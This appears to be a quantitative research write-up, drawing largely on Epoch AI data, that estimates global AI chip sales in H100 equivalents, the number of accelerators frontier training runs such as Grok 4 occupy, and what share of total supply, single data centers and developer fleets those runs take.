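The rows up to 2025 are based on Epoch AI's January 2026 quarterly table, updated with its later figures for Trainium2 and Cambricon. The table ends in late October 2025 for Nvidia, early November for Google and September for AMD. The 2025 row is calculated assuming that these three companies kept selling at their latest rate until December. Without this assumption, the year's total would be 8.3 million chips and 10.6 million H100e.

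With it, sales from 2022 to 2025 add up to 20 million H100e, about the same as Epoch AI's own figure for the end of 2025. Lohn and Musser's figure of 35 million a year was tens of times too high, even allowing for the makers missing from the first row.

The last row is calculated from growth. According to Epoch AI, the combined peak speed of all chips ever sold rose 2.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The quarterly figures add up to about 12 million H100e by mid-2025, which implies about 32 million by mid-2026, or 12 million more than at the end of 2025. The number of chips is less certain. The average chip sold in late 2025 was worth about 1.6 H100e, and a Blackwell GPU is worth about 2.5. Dividing the 12 million H100e added in the first half of 2026 by each value gives a range of 5 to 7.5 million chips. If shipments for the whole year grow 2.5-fold,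 as they did in 2025, the 2026 total will be around 30 million H100e.

The jump from 2.3 million chips in 2023 to 8.3 million in 2024 is partly an artefact, because the database has no figures for AMD, Amazon or Huawei before 2024. Those three account for about 2.2 million of the 2024 chips. The combined total for Nvidia and Google rose from 2.3 million to 6 million.

From 2024 to 2025, the number of chips shipped rose by 16 percent, while their total computing power rose 2.5-fold. Nvidia accounts for much of the difference. It sold about 3.8 million chips in 2024 and perhaps 4.3 million in 2025, but the 2025 chips were mostly the more powerful Blackwells, so their combined computing power rose from 3.3 million to about 8.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Amazon also stopped adding large numbers of its weakest chips. A training run's share of yearly supply can therefore fall quickly when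 measured in H100e, even if it hardly changes when measured in chips.

Epoch AI's model also gives higher figures than the public estimates of 500,000 H100s in 2023 and 2 million in 2024. Epoch AI estimates about 890,000 H100s in 2023 and 2.7 million H100s and H200s in 2024, so by its count sales tripled, while the public estimates imply that they quadrupled.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates for individual chips a 90 percent confidence interval of a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The yearly totals should be more accurate, because errors in separate estimates partly cancel when added together. But an error in a shared assumption, such as Nvidia's prices in a given year, would push many estimates the same way.

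### Doubling every seven months or every nine

Two growth rates for AI computing power are in circulation. The older one is 3.3-fold a year, which means doubling every 7 months, and the newer one is 2.5-fold a year, which means doubling every 9. If sales multiply by $g$ each year, the doubling time in months is

$$12 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln g}$$

The rates differ because they cover different years. Epoch AI calculated the older rate by fitting a single trend to quarterly sales from 2022 to 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That period includes 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. In October 2026, Epoch AI published the newer rate, which covers only the period since 2024, and put growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold. The quarterly table also shows this surge, with sales rising from about 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 in the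 last quarter of 2023.

Estimates of current supply should use the newer growth rate. At 3.3-fold growth a year, supply reaches almost 11 times its starting amount after two years, compared with about 6 times at 2.5-fold growth.

Missing data may also have raised the older rate a little. Epoch AI did not correct for the absence of AMD, Amazon and Huawei before 2024 because they made up less than 10 percent of the total in early 2024. That is true of all chips sold up to then, but the trend uses quarterly sales, and the three companies made up around 25 percent of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024. Their sudden appearance in the data therefore makes the trend steeper. By a rough calculation, removing this jump could lower the rate from 3.3 to about 3, which is still within the published interval.

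Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant evidence that it did. Sales could also have dipped between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin, Blackwell's successor, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

### Other counts

TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis-2Q26* (2026) counts AI servers, the machines that hold the accelerators. The Taiwanese market-research firm expects shipments of nearly 2.8 million servers in 2026, about 30 percent more than in 2025, which implies roughly 2.1 million that year. Dividing 9.6 million accelerators by 2.1 million servers gives an average of about 4.5 per server. A standard H100 server holds eight, so TrendForce's definition must include many machines with fewer. At the same ratio, 2.8 million servers would hold about 12.5 million accelerators, or about 6 million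 per half-year, which fits the estimate of 5 to 7.5 million for half of 2026.

TrendForce counts a server with newer chips as one server, however much faster it is than an older one, so its figure of 30 percent growth is compatible with computing power growing 2.5-fold.

Commercial research can be more detailed. SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model* lists quarterly shipments and average prices by product from 2023 to 2027, including forecasts. It covers Meta's own accelerators, which Epoch AI's database omits. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of them, but most were probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Epoch AI's database also omits chips from Microsoft, Intel and smaller companies such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks all the omitted chips together make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power.

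Published totals for the world's stock of AI chips range from 15 to 20 million H100 equivalents, mostly because they are from different times. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million. A few months later, Stanford University's AI Index gave 17.1 million. Both reported that the stock was growing 3.3-fold a year. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* described the Stanford figure first as 17.1 million GPUs and then, correctly, as the equivalent of that many H100s.

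The confusion did little harm at the time because the number of chips sold by the end of 2025 and their total in H100e both happened to be about 20 million. At the end of 2023, the number of chips sold was twice their H100e total. Since the start of 2026, the H100e total has exceeded the number of chips by a growing margin.

### From chips sold to chips at work

These figures are for chips sold, which can't be used for training until they are installed, connected and powered. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are ready for installation, though the 1.4 million chips that Amazon describes as "landed" could be either delivered or already running. Epoch AI's estimate of the hardware OpenAI uses allows for a delay of several months between Nvidia's sales and the chips' deployment.

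When sales grow this fast, even a short delay makes a large difference. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year and chips take three months to start work, the working stock is

$$2.5^{-3/12} \approx 0.80$$

or 80 percent of the number sold. At the end of 2025 that would be about 16 million H100e rather than 20 million. With a six-month delay, it would be under 13 million. A training run's share of the chips actually working would be larger to match, by a quarter in the first case and by more than half in the second.

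The database doesn't subtract retired chips, but this matters much less, for the same reason. AI chips probably last three to six years, and all the chips in the database from 2022 and 2023 come to only 1.6 million H100e. If their owners had scrapped all of them by the end of 2025, the total would fall by just 8 percent. Chips usually drop out of frontier training before they wear out. Epoch AI found in 2025 that, for Nvidia's designs since the V100, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

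H100e leaves out memory and communication, which matter most in inference because the chip has to keep a user's whole conversation in memory and read through it repeatedly. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index to account for both. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when models work as agents on long, many-step tasks. In the test case, each request has 262,000 tokens already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026).

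By this measure, one GB300, the most powerful Blackwell version, is worth eight H200s, but in H100e it is worth only about two and a half. The choice of measure also affects the world total. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold by a year earlier. Capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while peak computing power grew 2.6-fold. Blackwell chips supplied about 73 percent of the agent capacity but only half of the peak computing power.

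The index assumes ideal software, and when Epoch AI tested it with one model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted output. The index also describes a workload quite unlike the main phase of training, in which arithmetic usually limits the speed. Epoch AI considers its H100e conversions most accurate for training, so H100e remains the better unit for measuring a training run's share. H100e is less suitable for reinforcement learning, where the chips largely do inference because the model spends much of the time generating its own attempts at a task.

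## How many accelerators does one frontier run occupy, and what share of the supply is that?

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s for three months, or 0.16 percent of the AI computing power that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. The largest known run, which trained Grok 4, used about five times as much compute and would take 0.8 percent over three months. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so training a leading model can take less than 0.16 percent.

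### From training compute to a number of chips

A chip with a peak speed of $P$ FLOP/s and a utilisation of $u$ does $P \times u \times t$ useful FLOP in $t$ seconds. Dividing the training compute $C$ by this amount gives the number of chips:

$$\text{chips} = \frac{C}{P \times u \times t}$$

An H100's peak is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity. At 40 percent utilisation, it does about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs about 32,000 H100s, and one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 160,000.

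The table shows how many H100s a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs under other assumptions. For 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, multiply by five.

| Utilisation | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96,000 | 64,000 | 48,000 | 32,000 |
| 30% | 64,000 | 43,000 | 32,000 | 21,000 |
| 40% | 48,000 | 32,000 | 24,000 | 16,000 |
| 50% | 39,000 | 26,000 | 19,000 | 13,000 |

The highest number is more than seven times the lowest, although the training compute is the same throughout. Developers choose how long a run lasts, and Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop at around nine months, because longer runs make little economic sense when a developer that waited for better chips and methods could catch up. Over nine months, about 11,000 H100s would be enough for 10²⁶ FLOP.

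### A test on Llama 3.1

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in July 2024, to test the formula. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that makes 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure Epoch AI lists. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s and measured a utilisation of 38 to 43 percent.

At 40 percent utilisation, the formula gives about 27 million chip-hours, or 68 days on the full cluster. Meta reported 30.8 million, which would take 78 days. The estimate is about 13 percent too low, probably because measured utilisation leaves out the time a real run loses to broken hardware and restarts. Averaged over all the chip-hours Meta reported, utilisation was about 35 percent. This error is small compared with the uncertainty about runs whose developers publish nothing.

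### Reinforcement learning and lower precision

Reinforcement learning needs more chips for the same number of FLOP, because generating text one token at a time leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 percent for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text.

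If a fraction $f$ of the FLOP goes into reinforcement learning at utilisation $u_r$, and the rest into pre-training at $u_p$, the overall utilisation is

$$u = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1-f}{u_p} + \dfrac{f}{u_r}}$$

Suppose reinforcement learning accounts for a fifth of the computation in a 10²⁶ FLOP run and reaches 10 percent utilisation, while pre-training reaches 40 percent. Reinforcement learning then takes half of the chip-time, and overall utilisation falls to 25 percent. The run needs 51,000 H100s for 90 days, compared with 32,000 at 40 percent utilisation throughout.

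Developers have been putting more compute into reinforcement learning. xAI said it used ten times as much for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, as Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. An accelerator count based on typical pre-training utilisation will therefore tend to be too low for recent models.

Lower-precision arithmetic reduces the number of chips a run needs. With 8-bit numbers and the same utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 16,000 H100s. The real saving is usually smaller, because communication between chips doesn't speed up as much as the arithmetic does. Published FLOP totals rarely include the precision, which alone can change the number of chips by up to a factor of two.

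The difference will be larger on newer chips. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training compute on the forum LessWrong, says in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that Nvidia's Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, rather than twice as fast. H100e conversions use the 8-bit speed, so a developer that trained in 16-bit on Rubin chips would need 2.2 times as many H100e as the formula suggests.

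### The largest known runs

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, trained the two largest models with published compute estimates. Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in *Compute-intensive models*, a public database table, comes from the training time on 100,000 H100s and from xAI's statements about earlier models. xAI said that Grok 3 took around 15 times as much compute as Grok 2, which took more than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. GPT-4 used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Grok 3 should have used at least 3.2 × 10²⁶.

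The dates fit too. xAI's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis reached 100,000 H100s in early September 2024, five and a half months before Grok 3 came out. At 40 percent utilisation, that many H100s would need 133 days to do 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 246 million H100-hours, which would have cost about $490 million at rental prices of around $2 an hour. The FLOP and H100-hour estimates imply 57 percent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, well above what Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, even though Grok 4 used much more reinforcement learning. xAI may have trained partly in 8-bit arithmetic, or one of the estimates may be wrong. At 40 percent utilisation, 246 million H100-hours would produce only 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI warns that both estimates rest on xAI's often vague public statements.

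A report of much lower utilisation at xAI adds to the doubt. *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1 jer nije mogao riješiti probleme*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, cites The Information in putting utilisation at Colossus at about 11 percent, against 40 percent at rival laboratories. xAI had tried to link Colossus 1 to two sites more than ten miles away, and the older chips slowed the newer ones. It isn't clear that the 11 percent figure applies to Grok 4. If it did, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have required about 585,000 H100s for 90 days, more than twice the computing power Colossus 1 had when Grok 4 came out. The 246 million H100-hours would have produced only about 10²⁶ FLOP.

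The chip-hour estimate is better for calculating Grok 4's share of supply, because a chip is occupied however little arithmetic it does. Over 90 days, 246 million H100-hours would occupy 114,000 chips. The formula's figure of 160,000 is therefore probably somewhat high for Grok 4, but it is still a convenient round figure for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In a rare disclosure in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer said that most Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many used considerably less (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that outsiders generally overestimate what the company's models take to train. He also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN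 noted.

The statement leaves out the number of chips and the length and numerical precision of the runs. It also covers only "most" models. Nesov thinks the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more, and guesses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of that size would take about 96,000 H100s for 90 days.

Larger runs have probably begun, but no developer has published a total for one. According to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese news article, Musk said in April 2026 that xAI was training seven models at once at its newer data center, Colossus 2. One had 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 4's base model, and another had 10 trillion. xAI had not released Grok 5 by early December. Parameter counts alone don't determine compute, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and xAI hasn't said how much data it used.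 If xAI doubled both Grok 4's parameters in use and its number of training tokens, compute would quadruple to about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Such a run would take around 640,000 H100e for 90 days.

The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks so that staff could work on security and alignment. Nesov guesses that this run will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

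### Why outside estimates are often too high

Estimating compute is simple when a developer publishes either the model's size and the amount of training data, or the number of chips and the training time. For most leading models, outsiders have neither and must rely on indirect evidence.

One method estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each of several benchmarks, Epoch AI fits a curve to the scores of models with known training compute, then uses the curve to estimate a new model's compute from its score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the compute of models for which it was known. The estimates were wrong by an average factor of 2.2, and five of the seven were too high. The worst estimate, for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, was 4.6 times the true compute.

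Better training methods make this error worse over time. They let a new model reach the same score with less compute, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates the compute used to train it. For this reason, Epoch AI did not use test scores to estimate compute for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also avoids the method for models that reason at length before answering, since their scores depend partly on compute used after training.

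Remarks about cost can give a better estimate. Anthropic has indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If that means $50 million, it would buy 25 million H100-hours at about $2 each, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. Epoch AI's central estimate is 3.4 × 10²⁵, with a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. For the larger Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, Epoch AI had to reason from smaller Claude models and from competitors, and it labels its estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ speculative.

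Nesov worked backwards from what Anthropic charges users. The price of a model and the likely profit on it suggest how much computing each token takes, and so how many parameters are active, meaning in use for each token. If a model has $N$ active parameters and trains on $r$ tokens for each of them, its training compute is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times rN = 6rN^2$$

Nesov first assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter for the Opus 4 series, which gives 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov revised these to perhaps 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The original estimate assumed that Anthropic's chips ran at 60 to 70 percent of their potential when serving users. At a lower rate, the same price implies a smaller model. Because the formula squares $N$, cutting the model's size by 31 percent more than halves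 its training compute.

Extrapolating from one model to the next has also failed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each new GPT model had been roughly 100 times larger than the last. If that pattern had continued, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, but OpenAI broke with it in 2025.

These errors don't show that every company trains below 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though Anthropic can't see their figures. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that McCandlish also acknowledged that publishing such numbers can put a company at a competitive disadvantage, which is why labs usually keep them secret. OpenAI's and Google's largest runs could be several times larger than Anthropic's typical one.

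### Dividing by the supply

The table shows the two worked cases, 32,000 and 160,000 H100s, as shares of several measures of supply. The fleet in the table is OpenAI's, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025.

| Supply | H100e | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips sold by mid-2026 | 32 million | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| All chips sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million | 0.16% | 0.80% |
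| Chips shipped in 2025 | 13 million | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| One developer's fleet, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 1.9% | 9.4% |
| Largest single site, November 2026 | 1.11 million | 2.9% | 14% |

If sales keep growing at their recent rate, chip makers will have sold about 50 million H100e by the end of 2026. The larger run would then take 0.32 percent of the total and the smaller one 0.06 percent.

These shares depend on when the run takes place and whether the supply includes chips that aren't working yet. Grok 4 finished training by July 2025, when chip makers had sold only about 12 million H100e. A run on 160,000 H100s would have taken 1.3 percent of that supply, compared with 0.8 percent of the supply at the end of the year. If chips take three months to start up, about 16 million H100e were working at the end of 2025, and the two runs would take larger shares of those, 0.2 and 1 percent.

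The share of chip-time is smaller. The stock grew from about 7 million to 20 million H100e during 2025, an average of about 12 million if growth was steady. The two runs used about 0.06 and 0.32 percent of the chip-hours that this average stock could supply in a year. If all 20 million had run throughout 2025, the shares would have been about 0.04 and 0.2 percent.

Lohn and Musser also estimated 0.2 percent in their 2022 study, but the match is a coincidence. Their figure was a share of one year's shipments and relied on a supply estimate that was far too high, while the figure here is a share of chip-time. The two runs need similar amounts of compute, and the results agree only because supply has since grown enough to offset that overestimate.

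### The largest single sites

Developers usually want their chips in one place, so the size of the largest data centers is a better guide to which runs are practical than world supply is. Epoch AI tracks these sites using satellite images and permits, and found that the computing power of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

| Date | Largest site | H100e | Taken by a 10²⁶ FLOP run | Taken by a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run |
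|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 | 32% | does not fit |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 200,000 | 16% | 80% |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 300,000 | 11% | 53% |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 470,000 | 7% | 34% |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 | 4% | 21% |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (xAI) | 1.11 million | 3% | 14% |

New Carlisle is the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic. The figure for Colossus 2 comes from iXBT's *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026), which cites Epoch AI's data for early November. The record for electrical power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so a site's computing power can grow faster than its electricity supply.

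In early 2025, a run on the scale of Grok 4 would have used most of the largest data center in the world. By late 2026, the largest site could hold about seven such runs at once. If Colossus 2 ran a single job on all its chips at 40 percent utilisation, it could do 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 13 days, or 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. In practice, synchronising over a million H100e would probably lower the utilisation.

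Developers may share a site. Colossus 2 is used to train seven models at once and also supplies computing power to Anthropic. The agreements with Anthropic cover about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, 新智元 reports, citing SpaceX's filings with the US securities regulator.

Smaller sites can still host important runs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, or roughly 78,000 H100e. This is more than twice what a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs to finish in 90 days. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take the whole site about six months, assuming its Ascend chips also reached 40 percent utilisation.

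### The share since GPT-4

The next table compares earlier runs with the chips shipped in the year most of their training took place. To make the runs comparable, it lists each one as the number of H100s needed to finish it in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, whatever hardware the developer used. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4 before the H100 was widely available.

| Model | Main training year | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days | Year's shipments (H100e) | Share |
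|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2022 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 7,000 | 0.3 million | about 2% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 | 1.3 million | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 12,000 | 5.2 million | 0.2% |
| Grok 3 | 2024 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 148,000 | 5.2 million | 2.8% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | 13 million | 1.2% |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 32,000 | about 30 million | under 0.11% |

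GPT-4's estimated share is probably too high, because the shipment data for 2022 are incomplete. Grok 3's share is about 1.9 percent if calculated from the 100,000 H100s xAI actually had, which ran for more than 90 days. Some Claude models released early in 2026 must have trained in 2025, when fewer chips shipped, so their limit would be 0.25 percent.

The training compute of each year's largest known run grew about 24-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Annual accelerator shipments grew roughly 40-fold, so that run's share of shipments fell somewhat but stayed between 1 and 3 percent. Llama 3.1 405B, a leading model in 2024, took less than a tenth of Grok 3's share. Frontier runs therefore have no typical share, since capable models released within a year of each other can differ more than tenfold in compute.

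### How far off the share could be

For a run known to have used 10²⁶ FLOP, the main uncertainties are utilisation and length. Suppose that utilisation lies between 20 and 50 percent and length between 60 and 180 days, each with 90 percent probability, and that the two are independent. The middle values, 32 percent and 104 days, give about 35,000 H100s. Each range extends a certain factor either side of its middle: 1.58 for utilisation and 1.73 for length. They combine as

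$$F = \exp\sqrt{(\ln 1.58)^2 + (\ln 1.73)^2} \approx 2.0$$

The run therefore uses about 17,000 to 72,000 H100s, or 0.09 to 0.36 percent of all chips sold by the end of 2025.

For most models, the training compute is uncertain too. Epoch AI considers its "confident" estimates accurate within a factor of 3, its "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and its "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. If the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP figure could be off by a factor of 3, the calculation gives a range of about 47,000 to 650,000 H100s. The upper end is impossible for Grok 4, because Colossus 1 had only about 280,000 H100e in July 2025. Capped at 280,000, the range is 0.24 to 1.4 percent of the chips sold by the end of 2025.

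Even this range may be too wide. When a compute estimate was itself calculated from the number of chips and the training time, working back to the number of chips cancels any error in the assumed utilisation. Outsiders can then know a run's share of chips more accurately than its FLOP. The opposite is true of Claude, because Anthropic has given a limit on compute but no chip counts.

Training compute affects these estimates more than any other input. If a Claude model used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would fit Kaplan's "considerably less", it needed one-seventeenth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. Across plausible values, the length of the run changes the number of chips by a factor of 3, and utilisation changes it by a factor of 2.5. Excluding chips that are not yet in use makes less difference than either. The length of the run does not affect the share of chip-time, so compute matters even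 more for that estimate.

A secret run could be much larger than any of these. But the largest site had about 2.4 percent of all the computing power sold by the end of 2025, and about the same percentage in mid-2026, so a run would have had to use several data centers to take a larger share.

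## Why do developers hold far more hardware than one run needs?

Final training runs take up a small part of a developer's computing. In 2024, about 7 percent of OpenAI's spending on computing went to the runs that produced its released models, about two-thirds to experiments and other research, and about a quarter to answering users' requests. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e, while a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 32,000.

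A developer could put more of its hardware into one run, but it would have to stop other work. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used about half of them for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI needed those chips for its users and its experiments. By the end of that year, the same run would have needed less than a fifth of OpenAI's hardware, or about 320,000 H100e for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation.

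### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its total computing capacity over several years. It gave the figures as electrical power, which Epoch AI converted into chip counts.

| End of year | Power | Estimated H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million | 917 |

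The conversion starts with the power each chip needs. An H100 and its share of the server draw 1,275 watts, and other computing equipment in the data center adds about 14 percent, for a total of 1,453 watts. By the same method, a Blackwell GPU in a GB200 rack needs 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. One megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100s, or enough Blackwells to equal about 1,210 H100e.

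Epoch AI then has to estimate which chips OpenAI added each year. OpenAI rents mostly on long contracts, so its older chips stay in use while new ones arrive. Epoch AI assumes that the new ones matched the mix Nvidia was selling about three months earlier. If OpenAI adds $\Delta P$ watts of capacity, and chip $i$ takes a share $s_i$ of that power, needs $w_i$ watts and counts as $h_i$ H100e, then

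$$\text{H100e added} = \Delta P \sum_i s_i \frac{h_i}{w_i}$$

OpenAI added 1.3 gigawatts in 2025. Epoch AI's result implies that Blackwell chips used about two-thirds of that power and older chips the rest, which would add roughly 1.35 million H100 equivalents to the 386,000 from the year before. OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in two years while its electrical power grew less than tenfold, because the newer chips do more computation per watt.

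The largest uncertainty is what OpenAI meant by a gigawatt. The figures could cover only the computing equipment, or also cooling and everything else in the building. Epoch AI considers the first meaning about 90 percent likely, partly because the second would mean OpenAI has surprisingly few chips, just over 1 million H100 equivalents.

OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, a figure that can be used to check the power-based estimates of its capacity. If that capacity grew at a constant percentage rate from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100e over the year, it averaged about 900,000 H100e, and OpenAI paid about $2.07 per H100e-hour, close to the usual rental price of an H100. Epoch AI instead converts the year's spending into a rate for late December and estimates 1.64 million H100e, 6 percent below the power-based estimate. The two methods differ more for the end of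 2024, when the spending-based estimate is 506,000 H100e, nearly a third higher than the power-based one. Epoch AI relies on the power figures because OpenAI stated them for the end of each year, while estimating a year-end rate from annual spending takes more guesswork.

### The other large developers

Epoch AI has made similar estimates for the four other developers with the most computing. The estimates cover all the computing each developer used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

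| Developer | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's part of them |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's part of them |
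| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | The size of its data centers |

The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. xAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were in two well-studied sites, Colossus 1 and 2.

OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Because OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small, Epoch AI allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assumes that about half of this power ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than Blackwells. Raising Trainium2's share from 20 to 80 percent lowers the compute estimate by only 15 percent.

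Other evidence on Anthropic is mixed. Amazon's campuses in Indiana and Mississippi probably supplied it with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, and it rented many more chips elsewhere, so a total above 1 million is plausible. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, although according to the memo, it had about three-quarters as much power. Anthropic may have received many of its chips late in the year, and it probably paid less for Trainium chips and TPUs than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's GPUs.

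For DeepMind, the hard part is dividing up Google's chips. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. It has said that around half of its machine-learning computing went to Google Cloud, which includes business customers' use of DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's research and models used 35 percent of the Cloud half and 57 percent of the other half:

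$$0.5 \times 35\% + 0.5 \times 57\% = 46\%$$

SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took roughly 40 percent of Google's computing. If that were right and DeepMind's total were 46 percent, only 6 percent of Google's computing would be left for everyone who uses Gemini, including through Google Search. That seems too little, so DeepMind's total may be higher, or SemiAnalysis's estimate may be too high.

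Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running. Epoch AI assigns roughly half of them to Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develops its frontier models, and adds about 90,000 H100e of rented capacity. Epoch AI calls the split rough, and it relies on Meta's general statements and analysts' estimates.

### Experiments and final runs

The best evidence on how a developer divides its research computing comes from OpenAI's accounts for 2024. According to press reports of documents shown to investors, the company spent $3 billion on computing for training and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion for research, one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that the cost was spread over two years and that the actual amount was $2 billion, which brings research and development (R&D) spending to $5 billion and the total, including inference, to $6.8 billion.

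Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025. The most expensive was the large language model GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of these ranges, about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, give a cost of about $390 million. Adding the smaller amounts for GPT-4o, the video generator Sora Turbo and others brings the total to roughly $500 million, or a tenth of R&D spending.

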